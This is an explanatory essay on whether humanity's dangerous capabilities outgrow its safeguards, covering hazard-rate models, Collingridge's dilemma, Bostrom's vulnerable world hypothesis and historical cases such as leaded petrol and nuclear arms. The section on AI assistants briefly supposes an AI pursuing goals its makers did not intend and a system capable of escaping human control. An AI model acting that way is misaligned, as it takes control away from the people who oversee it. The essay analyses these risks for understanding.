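# Whether technological risks are outpacing mitigation, and how AI assistants change the balance

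## What does it mean to say that risk outpaces mitigation?

Many people who write about technology and catastrophe believe that humanity's ability to cause large-scale harm, through nuclear weapons, engineered diseases, climate change and artificial intelligence, is growing faster than its ability to prevent it. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026) is a recent example. It is the text of a lecture that Andrew Leigh, an economist and politician, gave at the University of Tasmania in May 2026. The lecture suggests that modern economies may produce dangerous capabilities more readily than the safeguards to control them, because inventors keep much of the gain from a new capability while most of the benefit of a safeguard goes to other people.

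The idea dates to 1922, when the American sociologist William Ogburn published his theory of cultural lag. According to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, he argued that inventions accumulate roughly exponentially, because a larger stock of cultural elements allows more new combinations. New machines then force changes in institutions and social structure, but those changes take time, and the lag is the period of disequilibrium in between. Howard Community College's *Sources of Social Change* retells one of Ogburn's own examples. In the decades after the American Civil War, factories made work far more dangerous, but injured workers could not get adequate compensation because existing negligence law tightly limited whom they could sue.

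Ogburn was concerned with maladjustment, whereas later writers were concerned with extinction. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in 1994 that humanity had become "powerful without becoming commensurately wise", and he imagined civilisations on many planets entering a "time of perils" that only some of them survive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in the economics paper *Existential Risk and Growth*, credit the philosopher Derek Parfit and others with stressing what such a period would mean for anyone who cares about the distant future. In the best-known modern statement of the idea, *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) argues that human power has grown enormously while human wisdom has barely grown, and that the widening gap puts the whole future at ever greater risk. He estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six.

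### Capability, defence and the hazard rate

Leigh works with two stocks instead of "power" and "wisdom", which are hard to check against evidence. Dangerous capability, A, is the knowledge and tools that people could use to cause large-scale harm, or that could cause it by accident. Defensive capacity, D, is the tools, rules, institutions and habits that prevent, detect or limit such harm. In biology, for instance, A includes cheap DNA synthesis and easier pathogen design, and D includes rapid diagnostics, disease surveillance, secure laboratories and vaccine methods that manufacturers can quickly adapt to new germs.

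The two stocks together set the hazard rate, δ: the probability per year that a given catastrophe happens, if it has not happened yet. In symbols,

δ = δ(A, D), with ∂δ/∂A > 0 and ∂δ/∂D < 0.

The hazard rate rises with dangerous capability (A) and falls with defence (D). Mitigation can therefore slow the growth of A, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, or add to D, for example by monitoring wastewater for new pathogens.

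The catastrophe is usually an existential one, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner define as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. But a hazard rate can be defined for any event, such as a pandemic that kills a million people or a week-long failure of the electricity grid, and one rate can rise without the others rising.

A yearly rate is not yet a forecast. To get one, add up the hazard rate over all future years. The sum is the cumulative risk, and the probability of surviving is e raised to minus that sum:

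S = e^(−X), where X = ∫ δ(t) dt.

In a simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner follow the economist Nicholas Stern in using a present-day hazard rate of roughly 0.1 per cent a year. If the rate starts there, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether it falls.

| Hazard rate | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year for 100 years | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.1% a year for 1,000 years | 1 | 37% |
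| 0.1% a year for ever | infinite | 0% |
| 0.1% a year for the first century, then half as much in each century after, for ever | 0.2 | 82% |

Long-term survival is possible only if the cumulative risk is finite, so the hazard rate has to fall towards zero quickly enough. If the rate is proportional to 1/t, it halves each time the elapsed time doubles, but the cumulative risk is still infinite.

### Three claims that sound alike

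The claim that risk is outpacing mitigation can mean that A is growing faster than D, that the hazard rate is rising, or that the total chance of catastrophe is high. Writers often switch between these meanings. Leigh said of biotechnology, "Risk worsens if A grows faster than D", which turns a claim about two stocks into one about the hazard rate. Ord likewise infers an ever-increasing level of risk from a growing gap. This inference needs an extra premise about how strongly A and D each affect the hazard rate, because we can't work that out from knowing only that A raises it and D lowers it.

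In a made-up case, the hazard rate is δ = kA/D², where A is capability, D is defence and k is a constant. Doubling capability then doubles the hazard rate, while doubling defence cuts it to a quarter. If A doubles every decade and D grows by only 50 per cent, capability is growing faster than defence. Yet each decade multiplies the hazard rate by 2/1.5², or about 0.89, so it falls by 11 per cent. A method for quickly making vaccines against any new virus might work like this, since one addition to D would offset many additions to A.

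The hazard rate can also rise when defence is growing faster. If δ = kA²/D, and D doubles each decade while A grows by half, the hazard rate goes up by 12.5 per cent a decade. This might describe a defender who has to guard every point of entry against an attacker who needs only one.

More generally, if the hazard rate is δ = kAᵃ/Dᵈ, it rises when a times the growth rate of A exceeds d times the growth rate of D. The exponents are elasticities, which give the percentage change in the hazard rate for a 1 per cent change in each stock. Comparing the growth rates alone is enough only when the elasticities are equal, which there is no general reason to expect. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, whose model has an overall level of technology in place of A, must assume that the hazard rate responds more strongly to safety effort than to technology. Without that assumption, catastrophe in their model is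 unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero.

A more basic problem with "A grows faster than D" is that neither stock has a natural unit. Defence against pandemics could be measured in money, in laboratories, or in the number of days between a first infection and its detection, and each choice gives a different growth rate. The hazard rate does have a unit, but nobody can observe it for extinction. Insurers can price the risk of a house fire, which Leigh puts at about 1 in 300 a year, because houses burn down often enough to count.

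The total chance of catastrophe can also be high while the hazard rate is falling, or low while it is rising. If the rate starts at 2 per cent a year and falls by 5 per cent every year for ever, the cumulative risk is still about 0.4, which means a one-in-three chance of catastrophe. If the rate instead doubles over a century, from one in a million a year to two in a million, the chance of catastrophe in that century is below 0.02 per cent. Claims about a "high" total need a time horizon, because any rate that stays above some fixed level greater than zero eventually leads to catastrophe.

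### Safeguards that come late, and safeguards that never catch up

The factory example is a lag in the strict sense, because the law eventually caught up with the new accidents. American states passed workers' compensation laws decades after the machines arrived. A widening gap is much worse, since the safeguards fall further behind and never catch up.

On a chart, the gap between risk and mitigation can widen even when the delay between them is constant. Suppose risk doubles every ten years, and mitigation always reaches a given level exactly ten years after risk did. Risk is always twice mitigation, but the absolute difference between them doubles every decade. The better test of whether risk is outpacing mitigation is whether the delay grows from one technology to the next, say from ten years to fifteen to twenty-five.

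A constant lag may be good enough for everyday harms. Early cities and factories pushed death rates up, as Leigh points out, but over the medium run richer societies built sanitation, health systems and safer workplaces that more than made up for it. People were harmed before the safeguards arrived, but each accident was also evidence about which law or machine needed fixing. If the harm is extinction, the same constant lag is eventually fatal. Where the hazard rate depends only on the ratio of A to D, a constant ratio means a constant hazard rate, and so infinite cumulative risk over time. Ord makes the related point that existential risks call for foresight instead of the usual trial and error, because there is no second trial.

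Leigh's welfare formula shows how extinction differs from other disasters. It adds up the value of consumption over time, multiplied by a term that equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A depression or a war lowers consumption for some years, whereas extinction sets all later value to zero. How bad extinction is depends partly on ethics. On what Parfit called the total view, the loss includes all the good lives that would have followed, while on a strict person-affecting view only harm to people who actually exist counts. The choice between these views affects the size of the loss but not whether the hazard rate is rising.

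Sociologists criticized Ogburn's concept of cultural lag as subjective, according to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, though it had a brief revival when atomic power arrived. In *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, Osborne argues that the concept suffers from ambiguity, selective bias and measurement problems, and concludes that it is unsound both as science and as theory. The encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag* objects that parts of a culture can change at different speeds without any of them being "behind", and that the metaphor relies on an assumption about what progress looks like.

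That last objection seems right about societies as a whole, since there is no set pace at which family life should adapt to the car. It is much weaker against a claim about a specific harm, such as injured workers without compensation or a pathogen without a vaccine, because we can judge mitigation by the harm itself, without a theory of progress. The complaint about measurement still applies in full to A and D.

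### Living with a technology and introducing one

The value of a late safeguard also depends on how the risk is spread over time. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, attributes the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. For example, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is one more year in which it could happen. Nuclear missiles that can launch within minutes are a human-made example. Transition risk, which the entry calls "step risk", comes from developing or introducing something new, and its size generally does not depend on how long the transition takes.

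With state risk, the hazard rate depends on the level of technology, and with transition risk it depends on how fast that level is changing. If an existing arsenal carries a 0.1 per cent risk each year, the total risk is about 1 per cent over ten years and about 5 per cent over fifty, so getting out of that condition sooner considerably reduces the total. If a new technology instead carries a single 2 per cent risk at its introduction, taking fifteen years over it rather than five does not reduce that risk unless people spend the extra ten years preparing.

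A late safeguard still does some good against state risk, because a treaty signed in year thirty offers protection in every later year. It may do no good at all against transition risk, because the defence has to be in place before the transition.

The Forum entry also argues that most existential risk must be transition risk, because most of it is human-made and human-made risks tend to be transition risks. That conclusion is too hasty, since the arsenals are human-made and have been a state risk for decades. AI, which the entry offers as perhaps the clearest case of transition risk, could easily be both. The arrival of the first system capable of escaping human control would be a transition risk, but if anyone could get expert help with a weapon at any time, that would be a state risk, because the danger would persist for as long as the help was available.

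### Where AI assistants come in

An AI assistant is a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text) offered for general use. People talk with it or run it as an agent that uses tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, to carry out tasks over many steps.

Most dangerous technologies add mainly to one stock, but an AI assistant can add to both because it supplies general skill, which attackers and defenders both need. Someone who uses an assistant to find a flaw in code can then exploit it or repair it. Leigh notes that better biological modelling improves both vaccine design and pathogen design. An assistant may also belong to A itself, if it acts on goals that its makers did not intend. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argued that AI could threaten humanity's existence without reaching human-level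 intelligence, and that safe and powerful AI could automate many of the measures that prevent other catastrophes.

The usual measure of an assistant's effect is uplift, which is how much better a person or group does a task with the assistant than with the tools they had before. If one in ten novices can complete some laboratory procedure using textbooks and a search engine, and three in ten can when they also have an assistant, the uplift is twenty percentage points. Comparing against novices with no tools at all would greatly overstate the assistant's effect. Uplift also varies with the user, since an explanation that greatly improves a beginner's chances may save an expert only ten minutes.

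Assistants that help attackers and defenders equally can still change the hazard rate. Suppose they raise both A and D by half. The hazard rate then falls by a third under the first made-up formula, δ = kA/D², and rises by half under the second, δ = kA²/D.

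## Why might dangerous capability grow faster than safeguards?

The definitions of A and D don't imply that capability grows faster than safeguards. People who expect it to usually rely on four premises: developers earn more from capability than from safety; safeguards require knowledge of harms that appear only once people use a technology; destructive power gets cheaper, so more people can get it; and a society cannot learn from a failure that ends it. Each premise faces a serious objection. Some are reasons to expect safeguards to come late, while others are reasons to worry if they do.

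### Who gains from capability, and who from safety

In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh writes M for the effort that someone puts into mitigation. Since mitigation works through both A and D, its effect on the hazard rate is the sum of two terms:

dδ/dM = (∂δ/∂A)(∂A/∂M) + (∂δ/∂D)(∂D/∂M).

Mitigation makes everyone safer, but whoever pays for it receives only part of the benefit. Leigh writes this as MSB(M) > MPB(M), meaning that one more unit of mitigation is worth more to society as a whole (the marginal social benefit) than to the payer (the marginal private benefit).

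Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent ten times that, $100 million, in expected losses around the world. A company that would bear 3 per cent of those losses would save only $3 million by paying for the safeguard, so it doesn't. A country that would bear 5 per cent would save only $5 million, so its government doesn't pay for it either.

Leigh traces the difference to five forces. One is that unborn people have the most to lose from extinction but cannot vote, buy insurance or sue. This matters only to those who count the absence of future lives as a loss, as on Parfit's total view, but the case for spending more holds without it. Leigh cites the economist Charles Jones, who calculated how much to spend on reducing the existential risk from AI. In some versions of the calculation, spending 1 per cent of GDP every year is justified even for people who give future generations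 no weight, and in Jones's baseline version the figure is above 8 per cent.

Survival is also a global public good. A safer laboratory in one country protects every other country, so each government has reason to hope the others will pay. Innovation also favors new capabilities over safeguards, which Leigh illustrates by saying that people are often better at inventing rifles than gun safes. A new capability brings its inventor profit or strategic advantage, while much of a safeguard's value goes to rivals.

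The fourth force is uncertainty. Leigh points to dangers that nobody has thought of, which get no budget. A century ago, no one worried about nuclear weapons or bioterrorism. Thin evidence alone does not explain the neglect of known dangers, because policymakers' estimate of the hazard rate could just as well be too high as too low.

Finally, politicians get little credit for prevention. If a government restricts access to dangerous pathogen sequences and nothing happens, it is hard to show voters that the policy worked, whereas everyone can see a crisis response. Despite warnings from SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika, many rich countries still lacked enough protective equipment and testing capacity in early 2020.

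These incentives explain why societies might spend too little on safety, but underspending doesn't by itself make safeguards grow more slowly than dangerous capability. If firms always put 2 per cent of their research budgets into safety, safety spending grows as fast as capability spending, even if 2 per cent is too little. For incentives alone to make dangerous capability outgrow safeguards, either that share has to shrink, perhaps because competition gets fiercer, or each dollar has to buy less safety than it used to.

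Moreover, firms do pay for safety. A carmaker whose brakes fail has to compensate the injured, pay higher insurance premiums and repair other cars with the same defect, and it loses customers. Workers' compensation laws in American states moved the cost of workplace accidents onto employers, which gave employers a reason to prevent accidents. Richer customers and voters may also demand more safety.

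Liability and customer demand work well against harms that are common and easy to trace. They weaken as the harm grows, because a firm cannot lose more than it owns. For example, a company worth $1 billion might sell a product with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of doing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is at most $1 million, so liability gives it at most a hundredth of the incentive it should have. Customers don't make up the difference, since they have far more reason to pay for their own safety than for that of strangers. Neither pressure does much to restrain a state that builds a weapon in secret, because it has no customers and seldom faces a court.

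Regulators can demand a safeguard before anything has gone wrong, but they have to know which safeguard to demand.

### Acting before anyone knows the harm

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a double bind. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody can tell what harm it will do, because the effects show up only with wide use. By the time the harm is plain, the technology is entrenched, and changing it is slow and expensive. Andrew Askland calls this later stage "lock in" in his introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). Other economic and technical systems have come to depend on the technology, so lawmakers may be unable to switch even to an obviously better alternative.

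In the Collingridge dilemma, people learn more about a technology's harms over time, but changing course also becomes harder. If they learn enough to act while change is still easy, no dilemma arises. The dilemma is most severe for technologies that spread quickly and do their damage slowly. A drug whose side effects appear within a week is much easier to regulate than one whose side effects take twenty years to appear.

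Lawyers have a related worry, which they call the pacing problem. In *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), Adam Thierer, a technology-policy researcher at George Mason University, quotes what he considers the best statement of it, written by Larry Downes in 2009: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Downes mostly welcomed the gap, which puts him in a minority among scholars of technology policy. Thierer regards Collingridge's dilemma as a restatement of the pacing problem, but even a slow technology can create the dilemma if its harms take longer still to appear.

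Gary Marchant, a law professor, argues in his 2011 book chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* that technology is speeding up while legal oversight is, if anything, slowing down. He points to exponential growth in computing power and similar gains in DNA sequencing and synthesis, and describes gridlocked legislatures, rigid regulation and slow courts. As a result, some problems fall under outdated rules and others under none. In one of his examples, the US Congress tied the obligations of polluted areas to a particular ozone standard and made no provision for changes to it, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically.

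Both speeds matter. If defence trails capability by τ years, and capability grows at a steady rate g, then

A/D = e^(gτ).

In the earlier example of a constant lag, capability grows by about 7 per cent a year and safeguards follow ten years behind, so the ratio of capability to safeguards stays at two. The ratio rises to about four if either the growth rate or the delay doubles, and to about sixteen if both do. It therefore increases only if growth accelerates or the delay lengthens.

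Marchant claims that technology is accelerating and that legislatures, agencies and courts are taking longer to react. His examples of exponential growth don't establish the first claim, because steady exponential growth has a constant percentage rate. The longer reaction times are better support for a widening gap, but law is only one part of society's defences. Faster DNA sequencing, one of his examples of rapidly advancing technology, also helps health authorities identify an outbreak, so some defences can speed up along with the dangers.

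Not all safeguards have to wait until someone identifies the particular harm. Negligence law requires reasonable care even from people using machines that are new to the courts. Marchant and colleagues discuss regulation based on principles rather than detailed requirements, so that new products don't immediately fall outside it. Resilience measures can work similarly, since a laboratory that sequences whatever genetic material is in wastewater may find a germ that nobody predicted. Leigh argues that such broad defences are more valuable than narrow ones against engineered germs, because these may not resemble natural ones.

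General rules are the weaker half of this reply. As Askland points out, officials cannot apply a principle well to a technology they misunderstand, and negligence was a general rule when it failed injured factory workers for decades. Resilience is more reliable, since a good mask filters a new virus whether or not anyone has studied it. But stockpiled masks don't help when the electricity grid fails, so people still have to guess what broad kind of threat is coming.

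### When more people can do the damage

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot un-invent a technology. Danger can also grow without new inventions, when an existing capability reaches more people.

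Bostrom's main example starts from the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if some glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could hardly have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If nuclear physics had been banned, the physicists who lost their jobs would have tried to guess the reason. Because glass and metal were everywhere, sooner or later people would have destroyed cities, some out of hatred, some for ransom and some just to see what would happen.

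The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing acts that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
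- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely. Many actors follow their own interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

By Bostrom's definition, civilisation is devastated if 15 per cent of all people die, if global GDP falls by more than half for over a decade, or if something equally bad happens. This threshold is much lower than existential catastrophe. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

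| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The technology has a hidden danger, and people set it off by accident | A physics experiment turns the planet into "strange matter" |
| 1 | The technology is so destructive and easy to use that the apocalyptic residual is enough | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate |
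| 2b | A great many actors each gain by doing slight damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one |

Wider access creates a Type 1 vulnerability, whereas Type 2a can arise with only two actors. The Cold War was nearly an example of Type 2a, with nuclear arsenals peaking at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. Bostrom remarks that if only one in a million actors able to launch a first strike would choose to, a handful of actors with that ability would not be very alarming. The same share is more alarming when millions of people have the ability.

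*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) models the survival of a technical civilisation with two parameters, the number of people able to end it (E) and the chance per year that each of them does so (P). If they act independently and P is small, the hazard rate is about E × P per year. The median survival time, by which there is an even chance that the catastrophe has happened, is about 0.7/(E × P) years. If P is one in a million, for example, the median is about 700,000/E years.

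| People able to do it | Hazard rate per year | Chance of catastrophe within a century | Median survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 1% | 6,900 years |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 10% | 690 years |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 63% | 69 years |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | almost 100% | 8 months |

The calculation uses the same share of malicious people in every row and assumes that every attempt succeeds. Without that second assumption, the hazard rate is E × P × s, where s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. If good defences and incompetence keep s at one in a thousand, a million capable people pose the same hazard as a thousand whose attempts always succeed.

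The calculation also assumes that newcomers are as likely to act as those who already had the ability, but they could be more or less likely. Long training probably puts off some impulsive people and gives others a career to lose, so P might rise as the need for training falls. But most people who acquire a dangerous ability along with a useful one may never think of misusing it, which would lower P.

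### Antidotes, and the scarcity of intent

Bostrom accepts that vulnerabilities can close as well as open. Nuclear bombs that were easy to make would stop threatening civilisation if someone found an affordable way to keep explosions from doing unacceptable damage. If cheap vaccines against any virus arrived before pathogens became easy to design, that vulnerability might never open. Some defenders of rapid progress conclude that faster research in every field would make people safer because defences would arrive sooner.

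As with any state risk, the risk from waiting depends on the hazard rate during the wait. At 1 per cent a year, a five-year wait carries a risk of about 5 per cent. With a million capable people, as in the last row of the table, the chance of catastrophe is 63 per cent in the first year. There may also be no antidote, which Bostrom suspects is true of nuclear weapons.

A different reply is that few people want to cause mass death, and fewer can organise it. Leigh cites Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone, who searched the historical record and identified 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019. The attacks killed 9 people and injured 806. Of the injured, 751 fell ill in 1984, when members of the Rajneeshee movement contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella. Leigh infers that terrorists kept trying but lacked capability.

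Thirty-three attacks in fifty years, in a world of billions of people, could mean that hardly anyone wants to attack in this way or that few who try succeed. The hazard rate is the product of these two factors, so a low total doesn't show which one is low. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is more informative, because it tried repeatedly to use biological agents and still had no large-scale success. It had the intent but a low success rate, so a tool that raised that rate could have made a large difference.

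In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković questions Bostrom's metaphor of drawing technologies from an urn. Engineers develop technologies in steps they can explain, usually from neighbouring technologies, so he thinks researchers could map the possibilities and find the black balls before anyone draws them. He compares such a map to a mechanic's mental picture of a car. Bostrom moves partway towards this view when he suggests that the balls' textures might give clues to their colour.

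Ćirković answers people who think such a map is impossible by listing confident predictions that failed, including Orville Wright's that no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris. He admits that these failures do not prove the problem can be solved. A good map could also help anyone looking for a black ball.

Ćirković also argues that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise a significant part of the apocalyptic residual, and that limiting their influence would therefore shrink it. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death. The mechanism is plausible, but the novel is not evidence of how many people it affects.

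Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would plausibly reduce Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future black ball would require. Suppose the required number is equally likely to fall anywhere, on a logarithmic scale, within the four orders of magnitude below the residual's present size. Halving the residual then helps only if the required number is between half the present size and all of it. That range spans 0.3 of an order of magnitude, or about 7.5 per cent of cases. In Sotos's model, by contrast, halving P halves the hazard rate. The results differ because Sotos assumes that one attacker is enough and models when someone will act, whereas Bostrom considers whether there are enough attackers at all.

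Other critics object to Bostrom's solution. He thinks general protection against Type 1 vulnerabilities would require policing thorough enough for states to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. Ćirković warns that more surveillance could radicalise more people, and the economist Robin Hanson worries that stronger global governance would create a single point of failure. Even if they are right, the world may still be vulnerable, and it would be even harder to make safe.

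### Failures that nobody survives to study

Collingridge's answer to his dilemma was to develop technology in small, flexible steps, so that people could learn quickly from mistakes and limit the harm from each one. This approach fails if a single mistake is enough to cause a catastrophe from which humanity can't recover.

Bostrom illustrates the point with two calculations by American nuclear scientists. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first nuclear test, Trinity, confirmed this in 1945. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They had assumed that only one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would contribute to the reaction, but both did, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned the inhabitants of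 downwind islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The scientists were able to correct that error, but no one would have survived to correct a mistake in the earlier calculation if the atmosphere had ignited.

A long run of survival is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the risk of civilisation ending had been 0.1 per cent a year since 1945, the chance of surviving eighty years would have been 92 per cent. If the risk had been 1 per cent a year, the chance would still have been 45 per cent. Survival so far is only about twice as likely at the lower risk as at the higher, so it is weak evidence that the risk is the lower one.

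However, large disasters often have smaller versions that people can learn from. A laboratory leak that infects three people can lead to better rules before another leak infects millions. Physicists learned from Castle Bravo itself that a careful calculation could overlook a major source of energy. Even devastation as Bostrom defines it could leave most of humanity alive to learn from it. The premise is strongest for harms that have no small version, such as igniting the atmosphere. But warnings help only if people act on them, and many rich countries were unprepared for COVID despite earlier outbreaks.

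### Which premises the conclusion needs

Anyone who says that dangerous capability is growing faster than safeguards has to explain why the ratio between them keeps rising. Any one of three causes would be enough: safeguards take longer to follow new capabilities, technology accelerates while that delay stays the same, or a shrinking share of effort goes to safety. Without any of these, the argument shows only that safeguards are late and too few.

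The fear of lone attackers or small groups depends on cheap access to dangerous technology, but the wider argument does not, since two governments with large arsenals can endanger everyone. If Jones's figures are even roughly right, the case for more mitigation does not depend on the interests of unborn people either. Irreversibility does not affect whether dangerous capability or safeguards grow faster, but if the harm cannot be undone, safeguards that catch up later will be too late to prevent it.

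## What does the historical record show?

One way to judge how well people coped with dangerous technologies before AI assistants arrived is to count the years between the first serious warning about a harm and effective control of it. Metal fatigue in jet airliners took about four years, and asbestos took a century. This test doesn't work for nuclear and biological weapons, because the worst they could do has not happened. The evidence about them comes mostly from counts of weapons, close calls and failed attacks.

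### Harms that happen often enough to count

Flying became much safer as it became more common. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, calculated that a passenger boarding a commercial flight had a 1 in 350,000 chance of being killed on it in 1968–77, 1 in 1.3 million in 1988–97 and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. The risk therefore halved about every nine years. Passenger numbers grew more than tenfold between 1970 and 2019, but the risk per passenger fell even faster, so fewer people died each year.

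Aircraft engineers learned what to fix from crashes. In January 1954 a Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean, and another did the same in April. Engineers put a fuselage in a tank of water, raised and lowered the pressure to imitate thousands of flights, and found that the metal cracked from fatigue. A redesigned Comet was carrying passengers by 1958. Preventing mid-air collisions took longer. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, but American airlines did not have to fit collision-avoidance equipment to all their large aircraft until the end of 1993. Collisions can still happen at low altitude. An airliner and an army helicopter that collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, were flying too low for the equipment to give avoidance instructions.

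Protecting the ozone layer is the best-known success against a global harm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in many spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. British scientists reported a seasonal ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Rich countries ended almost all CFC production by 1996, and developing countries followed by 2010. According to the UN-backed *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), countries have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the substances that the treaty bans. But because CFCs stay in the air for decades, the assessment projects that Antarctic ozone will not return to its 1980 level until about 2066.

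Leaded petrol went much worse. It went on sale in 1923, and the next year five workers died of lead poisoning after making the additive at a refinery in New Jersey. Public-health scientists warned in 1925 that exhaust fumes would slowly poison everyone else. Yet the United States did not ban leaded petrol for cars until 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. The benefits came quickly once refiners began removing the lead. *The Decline in Blood Lead Levels in the United States* (Pirkle et al., 1994) found that Americans' average blood lead fell by 78 per cent between the late 1970s and about 1990.

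| Harm | First warning | Effective control | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal fatigue in jet airliners | 1954, Comet crashes | 1958, redesigned Comet in service | 4 |
| Mid-air collisions | 1956, Grand Canyon | 1993, collision-avoidance equipment compulsory in the US | 37 |
| CFCs | 1974, Molina and Rowland | 1996 in rich countries, 2010 in the rest | 22 to 36 |
| Leaded petrol | 1924, refinery deaths | 1996 in the US, 2021 worldwide | 72 to 97 |
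| Asbestos | 1898, a British factory inspector's report | 1999, full British ban | 101 |

The delay in mitigation seems to depend heavily on how quickly the harm shows. A crash kills people at once, in a place where investigators can look for the cause. Asbestos takes decades to cause cancer, and lead lowers a child's IQ by a few points, a loss no parent can see. Collingridge's dilemma predicts this pattern.

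Commercial interests mattered too. DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, began supporting international limits in 1986, when it expected to be able to sell substitutes. The lead industry, by contrast, for decades funded much of the research on the safety of its own product. American refiners began selling unleaded petrol widely in the 1970s largely because lead ruined the catalytic converters in new cars.

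Five cases can't establish a trend, and they were chosen with hindsight. A historian who looks back from asbestos will find the inspector who was right about it in 1898, but not the inspectors who raised alarms about harmless products. Still, false alarms may be rarer than this suggests. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) includes a review of 88 alleged false alarms about health and the environment, only four of which were in fact false alarms.

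For frequent harms, these cases count against the idea that safeguards fall further and further behind. Safeguards came late, sometimes by a lifetime, and people died in the meantime, but the harm eventually fell. The delays also haven't grown with each newer technology, as CFCs took less time to control than lead or asbestos. Climate change is the largest exception. Scientists advising the American president warned him about carbon dioxide in 1965, and global emissions from fossil fuels were still setting records sixty years later. The damage comes slowly and falls mostly on people other than those causing it, and fossil fuels have been much harder to replace than CFCs.

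### Fewer warheads, weaker limits

The world had more than 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and 12,187 at the start of 2026, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*. By this measure, governments cut a dangerous capability by about 83 per cent. But according to Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, the total still falls only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. Military stockpiles held about 9,745 warheads that armed forces could use in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of them were on high alert. Kristensen and Korda think new warheads may soon enter the stockpiles faster than the two countries dismantle old ones.

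The number of warheads is only a rough guide to the hazard. Cutting it from 70,000 to 12,187 greatly reduces the damage that the largest possible war could do, but does not necessarily make war less likely. Alert levels, warning systems and communication between governments may affect that likelihood more. Arms-control treaties are one of the few safeguards that affect both the likelihood of war and the damage it could do.

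New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. It allowed each side to deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads and inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together*, 2026). The treaty had weakened before it expired, because the pandemic halted inspections in 2020 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted them further. Its expiry ended the official declarations that outside researchers had relied on. Kristensen and Korda put the number of deployed warheads at 4,012, while a separate count for the Federation of American Scientists by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) gives 3,912.

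No replacement for the treaty is in sight. In the Arms Control Association editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball says President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits while the two countries negotiated a new one. The American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Kimball calls this useful but badly insufficient, because these countries, along with Britain and France, have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. There were still no negotiations when he wrote in December.

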